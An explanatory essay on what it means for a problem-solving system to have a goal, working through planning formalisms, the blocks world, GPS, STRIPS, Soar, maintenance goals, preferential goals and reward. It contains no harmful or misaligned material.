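# What it means for a problem-solving system to have a goal, and how that differs from a goal specified from outside

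## What is a problem-solving system, and what can "its goal" mean?

A problem-solving system is anything that searches for actions that bring about some condition. A navigation app searches for a route to an address, and a warehouse robot for a sequence of movements that leaves every parcel at the right dock. Cox (2020) points out in *The Problem with Problems* that artificial intelligence researchers have described the problems of such systems in much the same way for over sixty years, as a starting situation, a goal, and some background knowledge about how to get from one to the other. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, took its problems in this form.

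People usually call the condition at the end the system's goal. That works in everyday use, but "its goal" can mean several things. It can mean the address the driver wants to reach, the address recorded in the app's memory, or the address that a passenger who can't see the screen might work out from the turns. People who agree on all of these facts may still disagree about whether any of them makes the address the app's own goal.

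### States, operators and plans

A state is a description of a situation at one moment. How much has to go into the description depends on the problem. According to the textbook section *State Spaces*, a state contains everything necessary to predict the effects of an action and to determine whether the goal holds. For a delivery robot that covers the positions of the robot and its parcels, and leaves out the colour of the floor. (If the task were to leave a parcel on the red tiles, the colour would have to go back in, so the goal partly decides what counts as a state.)

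An operator is an action together with the conditions that must hold before it and the changes it makes, which planning researchers call its preconditions and effects. Anything not listed in the effects stays the same. The state space is the set of situations a problem can be in, together with the operators that lead from one to another. A plan is a sequence of actions.

Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, in their textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, put these pieces together by writing a planning problem as a triple:

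P = (Σ, s₀, S_g)

Here Σ is the transition model. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function γ that gives the next state, so that γ(s, a) is the state that results from doing action a in state s. (The textbook also attaches a cost to each action, which matters little here.) The initial state is s₀, and S_g is the set of goal states. To find out where a plan π leads, one applies γ to its first action, then applies γ again to the result and the second action, and carries on until the actions run out. The final state is γ(s₀, π). A plan solves the problem exactly when that state is in the goal set:

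γ(s₀, π) ∈ S_g

The goal is a set because many situations may do equally well. Listing them all would be tedious and often impossible, so the planner receives a goal formula g, a short list of facts that must be true. The goal set contains every state that satisfies the formula: S_g = {s ∈ S | s ⊨ g}. Cox puts the formula itself in the triple and writes (Σ, s₀, g). The formula is text in the machine's memory, while S_g is a mathematical object that we can talk about whether or not anything inside the machine describes it.

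A goal test is a procedure that returns true if a given state satisfies the goal and false otherwise. The test matters because, according to the textbook chapter *Searching for Solutions*, an agent typically gets a description that lets it recognise a solution but no method for producing one. It therefore has to search, which means generating possibilities and testing them. Search in this sense takes place entirely on an internal representation, before the agent acts in the world, so a robot lifting cushions to find a set of keys is not searching in this sense.

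All this rests on strong simplifications, which Nau (2025) lists in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*: a finite world that changes only when its one actor does something, one action at a time, no uncertainty about what an action will do, and full knowledge of the current state. Nau grants that most real environments break these assumptions. They are rather helpful for studying goals, because nobody can attribute a puzzle about the goal to noise or bad luck.

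### A world of three blocks

The standard toy example in this field is the blocks world, in which a robot arm stacks blocks on a table. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, admit that it has little practical significance, but it is clear and simple, and they call it by far the most frequently used example in the planning literature since the 1960s. Cox uses a case with three blocks, A, B and C, and the goal "A is on B".

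The state space is small enough to write out, and Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, does so. There are 13 configurations:

- six single towers, one for each order in which three blocks can stand on top of each other
- six arrangements with a tower of two and the remaining block beside it
- one arrangement with all three blocks on the table

A block's position on the table makes no difference. "A is on B" holds in 3 of the 13 arrangements. In one, A is on B and C stands alone. The other two are towers, stacked from bottom to top as C, B, A and as B, A, C.

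Helmert allows two kinds of move. The arm can put one block onto another if both are at the top of their towers, or it can move the top block of a tower to the table. With three blocks, this gives nine actions, six of the first kind and three of the second.

Suppose all three blocks are on the table. The planner applies the goal test to this state, and the test returns false. Six actions apply, since each block can go onto either of the other two. The three moves to the table don't apply because every block is already there. The planner uses γ to compute the six resulting states and tests each one. Only the state that follows "move A onto B" passes, so the planner returns a plan with that one action, before any block has moved.

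A slightly harder start shows why this counts as search. In this one, C is on top of A and B is beside them, so the planner can't move A onto B yet. It can move C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C, but none of the resulting states passes the test. The planner then checks the states that can follow each of those and finds one that passes. The plan is to move C to the table, then A onto B.

The formula allows outcomes one might not expect. If the blocks start on the table again, the plan "B onto C, then A onto B" is also a solution. It takes an extra move and builds a tower of three, but A ends up on B, and the goal doesn't mention C. A user who wants C left alone has to include that in the goal.

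The 13 possible states of three blocks are easy to list, but ten blocks have 58,941,091 by Helmert's count. Planners for larger problems therefore store the rules that generate states and produce each state only when the search reaches it. Such a planner has a goal formula and a test for whether a state satisfies it, rather than a list of goal states.

### Four meanings of "its goal"

A *specified goal* is a condition that a designer or user, outside the system, says it should bring about or intends it to bring about. In the example, a person at the keyboard wants A on B. This is a fact about the person, and it would remain true if the planner had never started. The stated and intended conditions can differ, which causes practical trouble. A user may type "A is on B" while picturing the full tower with C at the bottom. If the blocks start on the table, the planner will return its one-move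 plan, which achieves what the user stated but not what they intended.

An *encoded goal* is an explicit structure inside the system that describes a condition and that the system's procedures can read. Here it is the formula on(A, B), stored in memory, where the goal test reads it. One can check for an encoded goal by changing it. If one replaces on(A, B) with on(B, C) and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, the same search from the same table returns "move B onto C". A comment in the source code saying that the program puts A on B is not an encoded goal, even if it is accurate, because no procedure reads it and deleting it would not change what the program does.

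An *ascribed goal* is a goal that an observer attributes to a system because it explains or predicts the system's behaviour. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about the program watches the arm. The blocks start on the table, and the arm puts A on B and then stops. The goals "have A on B", "have B covered" and "have exactly two towers" all explain this behaviour. If any set of configurations can be a goal, then a goal fits this run as long as it includes the final configuration and excludes the first. Each of the other 11 configurations can be in the set or out of it, so 2¹¹, or 2,048, different goals fit what the observer saw.

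More runs help narrow down the system's goal. If the arm starts with C on B and A on the table, a system whose goal is to have B covered would do nothing, while one whose goal is to have A on B would clear C away and put A in its place. An observer who has seen enough runs can predict the arm's behavior very well. Philosophers disagree about whether such an observer has discovered something about the machine or only found a convenient way to describe it.

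A *held goal* is a goal that truly belongs to the system. People disagree about what this requires, so the term is a placeholder, and using it doesn't imply that the blocks planner, or anything else, has one. If someone says the planner "wants" A on B and means it literally, is there any fact for that remark to describe beyond the user's wish, the formula in memory and the observer's prediction?

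Cox gives some reason for doubt about this planner, which he says "has no reason why this goal state is valued". If the world changes, the planner adapts its plan to still get A onto B, but the only justification is that a human supplied the goal. In his contrasting example, the blocks are the walls of a house, and a triangular block D has to go on top of A to keep the rain out. This goal has a reason behind it, since water in a living space is a problem for somebody. In the classical representation, though, only the researcher knows that reason, and the machine receives only the instruction to put D on A.

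Cox proposes a research programme for planners that can recognise problems, explain them and formulate goals in response. He does not claim to define when a goal belongs to a system. The definition his example might suggest, that a system holds a goal once it has a reason for it, leaves that question open. If the reason for the roof is to keep the house dry, then staying dry looks like another goal, and one can ask whether that goal belongs to the machine or to the builder.

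### Why the difference is easy to miss

In the simplest planner, one condition fills all four roles. The user wants A on B and types on(A, B). The program stores that formula and uses it in the goal test. The search returns a plan whose last state satisfies the formula, the arm carries out the plan, and an observer who has watched enough runs says that the goal is to have A on B. If the planner has any goal at all, this condition is the only plausible candidate. The notation makes the roles even harder to tell apart, because the letter g in the triple stands for the user's request, the data structure, and the explanation of what the arm does. Someone can therefore say "the planner's goal" here without deciding which of these they mean.

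A typing error can make the intended goal differ from the encoded and ascribed ones, even when every part of the program works as designed. If a user wants A on B but types the letters in the wrong order, the encoded goal is B on A, and an observer will eventually ascribe that goal to the program too.

The coincidence also lasts only as long as the planning does. Ghallab and colleagues give a short procedure for carrying out a finished plan. It observes the current state, checks that the next action applies, performs it, and repeats until no actions remain, then reports success. The goal is not among its inputs, so if somebody lifts A off B immediately after the last move, the procedure still reports success. According to the textbook, checking the outcome requires passing in the goal as an extra input and adding a line that tests for it. Otherwise, the program moving the blocks contains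 no description of the condition it is bringing about. The encoded goal was in the planner, which may have stopped running by then.

### Systems that learn

Many systems act without planning first. They follow a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation. For three blocks, a policy can be a table with 13 rows: if everything is on the table, put A onto B; if C is on A and B stands alone, put C on the table; if A is already on B, do nothing; and so on. A programmer can write the table by hand, or a learning procedure can produce it. If it is learned, the designer usually supplies a *reward*, a number that scores what happened, such as 1 whenever A is on B and 0 otherwise. *Training* repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise its score, and the *training objective* is the score used to make the adjustments. Somebody had to specify the condition to compute the reward, but the finished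 table need not contain it. A person can read a table of 13 rows, but Ghallab and colleagues warn that a policy learned directly from experience is usually a "black box", hard to explain or verify.

### The question about the system itself

Whether a goal is a system's own depends on facts about the system, so the user's wish can't settle it. By an undemanding standard, any formula in memory that the program's procedures read counts as the program's own goal, and the blocks planner has the goal "A is on B" as fully as any system could. A demanding standard might require a reason for the goal or the ability to give it up, and the planner has neither. The 13-row table raises a different problem because it can get A onto B from all 13 configurations, as reliably as the planner does, but contains no formula.

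## How does a search program represent and use a goal?

The blocks planner generates states and uses its formula only to test them. In their 1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture, Newell and Simon said that stating any problem means supplying a generator of candidates and a test for solutions. A program with only these can solve problems, but it gets very little information from each failed candidate.

### A goal to test against and a goal to read

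A bicycle lock with three dials works like a goal test. It shows whether a combination is right, but not which dials are wrong, so someone who has forgotten the number may have to try all 1,000 combinations. A slip of paper with the number on it specifies the same combination, but it lets that person compare each digit with its dial and turn only the dials that differ.

In the blocks planner, the procedure that picks the next state to generate gets back "true" or "false" from the goal test and nothing else. A programmer could replace the formula with a piece of code that returns "true" in the right 3 of the 13 arrangements, and the search would run exactly as before. (That code would be a doubtful case of an encoded goal, since the rest of the program can run it but can't read it.)

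If the search procedure can read the goal description itself, it can also compare that description with the present state and work on the differences. Or it can start from the description and work out what would have to be true just before the goal is reached.

The time a blind search needs grows quickly. Newell and Simon's first program, the Logic Theorist, written with the programmer Cliff Shaw, searched for proofs in symbolic logic. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) estimated that an exhaustive search would take hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in a few minutes. The program relied on several rules of thumb, so the whole gain can't be credited to its use of the goal.

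### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's three makers gave it the axioms and 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and it proved 38 of the theorems. But its methods worked only for logic. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), the makers then wanted a single system that could model human behaviour across many domains. The result was the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) is dated 30 December 1958, and *Computers and Automation* (1959) printed the version they presented at a conference in Paris the following June.

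GPS works with objects and operators. An object can be a formula, a chess position or any other state, and an operator turns one object into another, "as a saw applied to logs produces boards". Every goal in the basic program belongs to one of three types, and each type has its own method:

- Transform object a into object b. The method compares a with b and finds a difference, d. It sets up the goal of reducing d, which gives a new object c if it succeeds, and then the goal of transforming c into b.
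- Reduce the difference d between a and b. The method looks for an operator that is relevant to d and sets up the goal of applying it to a.
- Apply operator q to object a. The method sets up the goal of transforming a into the kind of input that q accepts. If that succeeds, it produces q's output.

The methods call one another in a cycle, in which a transform goal creates a reduce goal, which creates an apply goal, which creates another transform goal, until something matches. Newell and his colleagues called this *means-ends analysis*. Their everyday example is a parent who wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference between where the child is and where the parent wants the child to be is distance, which a car can change. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone. Making the phone call is now a goal,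 although the parent had no interest in making one at the start.

To reduce a difference, the program needs some idea of which operators affect it. GPS gets this from a *table of connections*, which links each kind of difference to the operators worth trying. For logic there were six kinds of difference and twelve operators. The traces that Computers and Automation printed show these links, among others:

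| Difference between two formulas | Operators that GPS tries |
|---|---|
| The parts are in a different order | R1 (swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or"); R2 (turn "if A then B" into "if not B then not A") |
| The connective is different | R5 (rewrite an "or" as a negated "and", or the reverse); R6 (turn "if A then B" into "not A or B", or the reverse) |
| One is negated and the other is not | R2; R5 |

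The program also has a ranking of the differences by importance, with a missing variable at the top and a difference in order at the bottom. It works on the more important differences first, even if removing one introduces a few less important ones.

In one of the printed problems, Goal 1 is a transform goal, to turn R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R. In words, GPS has to get from "R, and if not P then Q" to "Q or P, and R". When the program compares the formulas, it finds R on the left of one and on the right of the other, so Goal 2 is to reduce this difference in order. The table links order to R1, so Goal 3 is to apply R1. Goal 4 is to transform the formula into a form R1 applies to. The formula already has that form, so the program swaps the two sides and gets (¬P → Q) ∧ R.

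Goal 5 is to transform this new formula into the target. Its left part has "if" where the target has "or", and Goal 6 is to reduce that difference. The first operator in the table is R5, which can't be applied to an "if". Goals 7 and 8 (apply R5, and get the formula into a form R5 accepts) therefore lead to another difference in connective. Goal 9 would be to reduce that difference, but the program rejects this goal because the new difference is no easier than the one in Goal 6. Without this check, the program could keep setting itself the same task at ever greater depth. In Goals 10 and 11 it tries R6 instead, and the left part becomes P ∨ Q. Goals 12 to 15 swap P and Q the same way Goals 2 to 4 moved R. At Goal 16 the program finds that the two formulas are identical and stops.

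### Missionaries and cannibals

*Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) gives a trace of GPS working on a river-crossing puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals are on the left bank with a boat that holds two. All six have to reach the right bank, and cannibals may not outnumber missionaries on any bank where there are missionaries.

The opening below comes from working through the three methods by hand, not from the printout. It assumes that the ranking puts the cannibals' position first and that the program doesn't set how many people cross until it carries out the crossing. The indentation shows which goal created which.

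- Goal 1: transform the starting state into the state with all six people on the right bank.
  - Goal 2: reduce the number of cannibals on the left.
    - Goal 3: apply a crossing that takes cannibals from left to right.
      - Goal 4: transform the state into one that allows this crossing. It already does, so two cannibals cross.
  - Goal 5: transform the new state into the state with everyone on the right.
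    - Goal 6: reduce the number of cannibals on the left, where one remains.
      - Goal 7: apply a crossing that takes cannibals from left to right.
        - Goal 8: transform the state into one that allows this crossing. The boat is on the wrong bank.
          - Goal 9: reduce the difference in the boat's position.
            - Goal 10: apply a crossing from right to left.
              - Goal 11: transform the state into one that allows this crossing. It already does, so one cannibal rows back.
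          - Goal 12: transform the result into a state that allows the crossing in Goal 7. It already does, so two cannibals cross.

All three cannibals are now on the right with the boat, and the missionaries are still on the left. Goal 10 puts a cannibal on the left bank even though Goal 6, a few levels up, is to have fewer of them there. The program can do this because Goal 9 concerns only the boat. The program works on one goal at a time, and a memory cell holds that goal's name, as Newell (1963) explains in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*. The other goals stay in memory as a network, so the program can go back up to Goal 7 when the boat has returned.

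The puzzle gets harder for this approach later on. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings, and on the sixth a missionary and a cannibal both have to go back to the left bank. This is the worst step in the solution as measured by how many people are across, and a program that required visible progress at every step would never take it.

These goals are physical records in a machine with very little memory. In the version Newell describes, each goal took 100 to 150 words of storage, and the working space was at most 16,000 words. Somewhere between 100 and 160 goals would fill that space, leaving no room for the objects they refer to, though the program could move some goals to auxiliary storage.

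### From the puzzle to the goal in memory

The person who sets this puzzle wants everyone to get across and no one to be eaten. GPS can't use that goal until a person has translated it. Newell divides the program into three parts. The core contains the general methods and refers only to objects, operators and differences in the abstract. People wrote a separate *task environment* for each class of problems, containing what the core needs for that class. The Experimenter converts the inputs into the program's internal form, sets everything up, and passes the problem to the core. When Newell ran the logic problem above, the computer went through 35,592 cycles before the core printed its first goal.

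The people who wrote a task environment had to supply its objects, operators and differences, a ranking of the differences, and the table of connections. Newell's guide to adding a new environment has twenty headings. The version he describes had only two complete environments, logic and the river puzzle. The river puzzle needed a special routine for the crossings because the notation for logical operators didn't suit them.

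Much of the thinking can happen in this translation. If the state records which bank each of the six people and the boat are on, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A person who notices that the missionaries are interchangeable, and so are the cannibals, can record just the number of each on the left bank and the side the boat is on. That leaves 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, a reduction of three quarters before the program starts.

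The translation also puts only part of what the person wanted into the structure that GPS calls the goal. "Everyone on the right bank" becomes the target object in Goal 1, while the rule about who may be left with whom goes into a separate admissibility test. If somebody deleted that test but left the goal unchanged, the program could leave one missionary with three cannibals on the way and still report success.

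### Where GPS fell short

The GPS paper in Computers and Automation calls a method's rules of thumb "heuristics" and stresses that they seldom guarantee anything. It also admits that its printed examples concentrate on the correct path and so give a poor idea of how much trial and error the program goes through.

Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead. An added planning method is meant to make up for this. It strips some detail from a problem, solves the simpler version, and uses the solution as an outline for the original. In logic, it ignores the connectives and the order of the symbols. In the paper's example, the first outline the program tried called for rules R8, R11 and R12 in turn, but the program couldn't carry it out once the missing detail was restored. The second outline, which called for R8, R8 and R12, worked. The failed attempt still took time, which according to the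 paper must be counted against the method.

Some problems don't fit the three goal types. In chess, control of the centre is a feature of a single position rather than a difference between two, so it would need a new kind of goal with its own method. Solving an equation in one variable would also need one. GPS did prove the identity (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals. A student who had learned to "reduce everything to sines and cosines" would recognise the route, but the program had no such rule, and its designers conceded that it got there "only in a cumbersome fashion". They thought a better version would have to learn special methods for each subject.

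GPS was general in the sense that the same three methods ran on both logic and trigonometry, which none of its designers' earlier programs could have done. A person still had to prepare each subject by hand. Its designers thought GPS could take over one part of this work, making the table of connections. R1, for example, has A and B in one order on its left side and the opposite order on its right, so a program that compared the two sides could work out that R1 affects order.

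### Working backwards with STRIPS

STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971 for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, builds that idea in. Each operator lists its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. The program finds operators relevant to a goal by searching the lists of added facts, so nobody has to write a separate table.

STRIPS describes the world as a set of logical formulas and first tries to prove the goal from them. If the proof succeeds, the goal is already true. If it doesn't, STRIPS uses the unfinished proof the way GPS uses a difference. It looks for an operator whose added facts would help complete the proof, and makes that operator's preconditions a new subgoal.

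The earlier blocks example, with C on A and B beside them, shows the effect. The goal is on(A, B). "Move A onto B" adds that fact, but it requires that nothing is on A or B. B is clear but A isn't, so "nothing is on A" becomes the subgoal. "Move C to the table" would achieve it, and that action is possible right away because nothing is on C. The planner has found the last step first, so it carries out the two steps in the opposite order. The earlier forward search began by generating every state that could follow the start, including one with B on C, which is irrelevant to the goal.

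Working backwards doesn't remove the need for search. Moving C onto B would also clear A, but then B would be covered, and the planner would have to notice this and either try again or clear B afterwards. A slightly longer goal causes more serious trouble. Suppose that the user wants A on B and B on C, from the same starting position. A planner that finishes one part before it begins the other has two ways to go about this:

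- If it puts A on B first, it moves C to the table and A onto B. To get B onto C it then has to take A off again.
- If it puts B on C first, the result is a tower with A at the bottom. To get at A, it then has to take both of the others off.

The shortest solution mixes steps for the two parts of the goal by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Planning researchers call this case the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman. The procedure's plan goes wrong because of how it divides the goal into subgoals, even though the encoded goal is correct and the program can read all of it.

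### How Soar creates subgoals

In GPS, each method includes an instruction to set up subgoals, whereas Soar creates subgoals when it can't decide what to do next. *Soar* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1986) introduced the system as a foundation for general intelligence, and *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) describes this way of creating subgoals in detail.

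Soar has a *working memory* for the current situation and a long-term memory made of rules. When a rule's pattern matches something in working memory, the rule adds its result there. For each active goal, working memory contains a *context*, which consists of the goal and slots for the set of states and operators in use, the current state, and the current operator.

To fill a slot, Soar first applies all the matching rules and adds their results, repeating this until no more rules match. Some of the results are *preferences*, short statements such as "operator o1 is best for state s1, problem space p1 and goal g1". Other preferences mark an option as acceptable, prohibited, or better than another option. A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to choose what fills the slot. A preference can name the goal it applies to, in which case it counts only when that goal is in the context.

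Soar reaches an *impasse* when there are too few preferences to determine a choice or when they conflict, and it automatically creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse. Suppose that all three blocks are on the table, six moves are possible, and no rule favours any of them. The subgoal is to choose between the six, and it has its own context, in which Soar can try out each move internally and evaluate the outcome. Once Soar finds that "move A onto B" leads to the desired state, a rule can add a preference for that move. Soar can then make the choice in the original context, and the subgoal ends. If Soar can't evaluate a move either, it reaches a second impasse inside the first and creates a further subgoal below the first.

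The subgoal of choosing between six moves concerns the program's own decision rather than the blocks. It arose during the run because the program lacked some knowledge. It is an encoded goal that matches nothing the user stated, though the designers wrote the general rule that produces such goals.

Soar can also lose a subgoal by learning. When a subgoal produces a result, Soar stores a new rule that summarises how it got there. The next time the same situation comes up, this rule can supply the preference immediately, so there is no impasse and no subgoal. The arm makes the same move on both occasions, and somebody watching it would have no way of telling that a goal was present behind the first move and absent behind the second. (Newell's "knowledge level", a way of describing an agent purely by its goals and its knowledge, leaves out this kind of internal detail on purpose.)

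### What the goal controls, and who sets it

Changing the formula in the blocks planner changes the state at which the search stops, but not the order in which the planner generates states.

In GPS, the same kind of change affects the first step. Suppose the target in the logic problem is R ∧ (P ∨ Q) instead of (Q ∨ P) ∧ R. R is now on the correct side from the start, so the first difference the program finds is the "if" that should be an "or", and the first operator it succeeds in applying is R6 rather than R1. With the original target, saying that GPS swapped the two sides because R had to be on the right describes something that happened inside the machine. Goal 2 recorded the difference in R's position, and GPS created Goal 3 because of Goal 2.

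The encoded goal in these programs guides the search as well as ending it, which is good evidence that "goal" is not merely a figure of speech here. But the goal doesn't guide the search alone. If someone emptied the table of connections, GPS could still read its goal and find the difference, but it would have no operator to try.

The top-level goal comes from outside the program. In Newell's guide, part of the Experimenter's job is "to present GPS with the problems we wish it to attempt". Similarly, the Logic Theorist's makers loaded the program, gave it a formula and instructed it to find a proof. From then on, in Newell and colleagues' words, "the program plus the task uniquely determines its behavior". Soar creates subgoals out of impasses, but its top-level goal comes with the task.

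GPS can reject a goal. Before it tries any method, it evaluates whether the goal is worth achieving and whether success seems likely. For example, it rejected Goal 9, a subgoal of Goal 6, because Goal 9 was no easier than Goal 6. GPS can reject a subgoal in this way as a poor means to the goal above it. A top-level goal has no goal above it, so GPS has no standard for judging whether it is a poor thing to aim at. This is close to Cox's complaint that a planner has no reason for valuing its goal state.

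The 1959 paper contains the same gap and apparently doesn't mention it. In its definition, a problem exists when a problem solver "desires some outcome" and doesn't immediately know how to get it. A page later, the program's flow chart starts with a box labelled "Command to achieve goal".

A goal given to a program as a command may still be the program's own. Newell, Shaw and Simon built GPS to imitate college students who had solved logic problems while thinking aloud. Those students also got their goal from an experimenter, yet most people would still say that a student absorbed in a proof had the goal of finishing it. But the student had agreed to take part, presumably for some reason, and could have quit halfway through to do something more worthwhile, whereas GPS stops only when it reaches the target or runs out of things to try.

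## What can a goal be besides a state to reach?

GPS stops when it reaches its target. Most AI programs of its era and the decades after had goals of this kind, and Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, give the idea an exact form. They write a goal as a pair:

G = {s_c, S_f}, where s_c ∉ S_f

Here s_c is the system's current state and S_f is a set of final states, which corresponds to S_g in the planning triple. The current state must not be a final state, and reaching any final state ends the goal. Two goals are equivalent if they have the same final states, wherever the system starts.

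For "A is on B", S_f contains 3 of the 13 arrangements of the blocks, and s_c can be any of the other 10. But A may already be on B when the user types the request. In the planning triple, this is an easy problem that a plan with no actions solves. Under Covrigaru and Lindsay's definition, the system has no goal, even though the formula on(A, B) is in its memory.

### Doing the dishes and keeping the cabinets full

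Their two examples about dishes show how a goal to maintain a state differs from a goal to reach one. In the first, a mother asks her son Mark to do the dishes in a full sink. He achieves this goal once all those dishes are clean, and the goal then ends. In the second, a butler tells a newly hired maid to make sure that there are always clean dishes in the kitchen cabinets. She can't complete this goal in a single day, because she has to keep clean dishes in the cabinets from then on.

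Covrigaru and Lindsay call Mark's goal "achievable" and the maid's "homeostatic", though the more common names are *achievement goal* and *maintenance goal*. Their formal definition fits Mark's goal. But if the cabinets are full on the maid's first morning, the current state is already in S_f, so by that definition she has no goal. Yet she clearly has a duty, and she would fail at it if she threw the dishes away.

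Covrigaru and Lindsay recognize the gap and partly fill it with achievement goals. Whenever the clean dishes run out, the current state leaves S_f and the maid gets a new achievement goal, like Mark's. This works as long as a lapse does no harm, as when a household has no clean plates for ten minutes. But a robot that has to keep its battery from running flat can't wait until that happens, because by then it can't drive to the charger.

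For such cases, Covrigaru and Lindsay suggest marking some states as *borderline*, so that the system acts when it enters one, while there is still time. For example, the robot could treat any charge below 20% as borderline. They call this "only a patch", because physical systems are continuous in time, action and energy, and the definition (which they base on one of Newell's) divides them into separate states.

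The 13 arrangements of the blocks are too coarse a state space for the goal of keeping A on B. Suppose passing lorries shake the table, and A is creeping towards the edge of B. The system should act before A falls, but in every arrangement A is either on B or off it. Somebody would have to divide the states more finely and decide how close to the edge is too close.

Another remedy is to define the goal over the whole run. If s_t is the state at time t, the same set S_f gives at least three different goals:

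- Achievement: s_t is in S_f at some time t.
- Strict maintenance, as with the battery: s_t is in S_f at every time t.
- Maintenance with repairs, as with the dishes: whenever s_t is outside S_f, the system gets back into S_f at some later time.

"A is on B" picks out a set of arrangements. It doesn't settle which of these three things the user is asking for.

### A preference, other things being equal

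Even goals that apply to a whole run only sort runs into successes and failures. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, object that this is too crude a basis for choosing actions. Such a goal gives a planner no way to choose among several plans that achieve it, and no guidance when no plan does.

Wellman and Doyle argue that a system can have a goal and still prefer many outcomes in which the goal isn't met to many in which it is. They use another stock example from planning research, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey would be better off getting no bananas and winning the state lottery ten years later than getting a few poor bananas after a long time and slipping on a peel along the way.

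Their definition therefore compares only outcomes that are alike in every other respect. Let g be the condition, and let x describe everything else about an outcome. Then g is a goal if, for every x that is possible both with and without g,

(g, x) ⪰ (not g, x)

where ⪰ means "is at least as good as". It is a *strict* goal if g makes the outcome better for at least one x.

Treating each part of a task as a separate goal helps when a system can achieve only some of what it was asked to do. Suppose a robot has three parcels to deliver. If its goal is "all three parcels are at their docks", delivering two counts the same as delivering none. If each delivery is a separate goal, one outcome is at least as good as another when it achieves every goal the other achieves and everything else is equal. Delivering parcels 1 and 2 then ranks at least as high as delivering parcel 1 alone.

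The eight possible combinations of delivered parcels make 28 pairs, and the rule ranks 19 of them. In the other nine, each outcome achieves something that the other doesn't, as with parcel 1 alone against parcel 2 alone, or parcels 1 and 2 against parcel 3 alone. Delivering two parcels isn't necessarily better than delivering one, since parcel 3 might contain medicine and the other two junk mail. Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals are inadequate as the only basis for rational action. Someone also has to specify how strong the competing preferences are.

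Their definition has an awkward consequence, which they illustrate with a raincoat. Suppose I would rather not be out in the rain, and that I want a raincoat on if I am out in it and off if I'm not. "I am wearing a raincoat" is not a goal here, because the preference reverses with the weather. Now suppose we stop recording whether I am out in the rain, and record two other facts instead:

- I am wearing a raincoat and am not out in the rain.
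- I am not wearing a raincoat and am not out in the rain.

When I am not out in the rain, taking the coat off changes both of these facts, so other things are no longer equal. That leaves only the comparison in the rain, where the coat is better. Wearing a raincoat has therefore become a goal, although my preferences haven't changed. Wellman and Doyle suggest looking for a more basic description, such as "I am dry".

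Planners like STRIPS split a goal into subgoals and work on each, but Wellman and Doyle show that the parts of a goal need not be goals themselves. A cook may want a cracked egg in a hot pan, but prefer the egg in its shell if the pan is cold. A planner that treats heating the pan and cracking the egg as separate goals will treat cracking the egg as desirable even when the pan is cold.

Wellman and Doyle still want planners to use goals, because goals narrow the search and give a simple test for when to stop. They also point out that their definition covers only half of a goal's role in a planner. Adopting a goal involves some commitment to pursuing it, whereas a person can prefer speaking Finnish to not speaking it, other things being equal, without ever trying to learn it.

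### A set of constraints

When several conditions have to hold at once, it may be unclear which of them is the goal. Herbert Simon, one of the designers of GPS, worked on this problem in his studies of organisations. In his 1955 theory of "satisficing", as Wellman and Doyle describe it, a goal is a threshold that a result must meet to be satisfactory, even if it is not the best possible result. In a 1964 essay, he argued that an organisation's decisions usually have to satisfy a set of constraints, and that it is better to call the whole set the goal than any one constraint in it.

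Suppose a courier company needs rounds that deliver every parcel by noon and cost less than £2,000 in fuel. One dispatcher thinks up cheap rounds and throws out any that would miss noon. Another thinks up fast rounds and throws out any that would cost too much. Both would accept the same rounds, but an observer would probably say that the first is trying to save money and the second to be punctual.

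According to Simon, part of this difference comes only from how each dispatcher searches. One uses the budget to generate candidates and the deadline to test them, and the other does the reverse. Simon allowed that motives matter too, because the people deciding may care more about one constraint. The choice of generator can also affect the result. A dispatcher who goes through the rounds from cheapest to most expensive and stops at the first acceptable one will have less time to spare before noon than a colleague who starts with the fastest.

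The missionaries and cannibals puzzle has the same split in GPS, where the target guides the search and the safety rule is only a test. The person who set the puzzle presumably cares at least as much about nobody being eaten as about reaching the target. Because that condition has to hold after every crossing, it is a maintenance goal, which GPS does not have among its goal types.

### Utility and reward

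When the parcel robot's three goals conflict, it can choose between them using a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If delivering parcel 3 is worth 5 and delivering each of the others is worth 1, then delivering parcel 3 alone is better than delivering the other two together. When outcomes are uncertain, the robot can average their numbers, weighted by probability, so a 50% chance of delivering parcel 3 is worth 2.5.

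Reward spreads the scoring over time. The system receives a number after every step, and its *cumulative reward* is the sum

r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* δ, usually a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is 1 for every step on which A is on B, and δ is 0.9. If A is on B from the first step onwards, the total is 10. If A gets there two steps later and stays, the total is 8.1. A system that maximises this sum will put A on B quickly and put it back if it falls off, so one score does the work of an achievement goal and a maintenance goal.

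The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected value of such a sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and all goals have this form, then solving reinforcement learning is enough for building AI.

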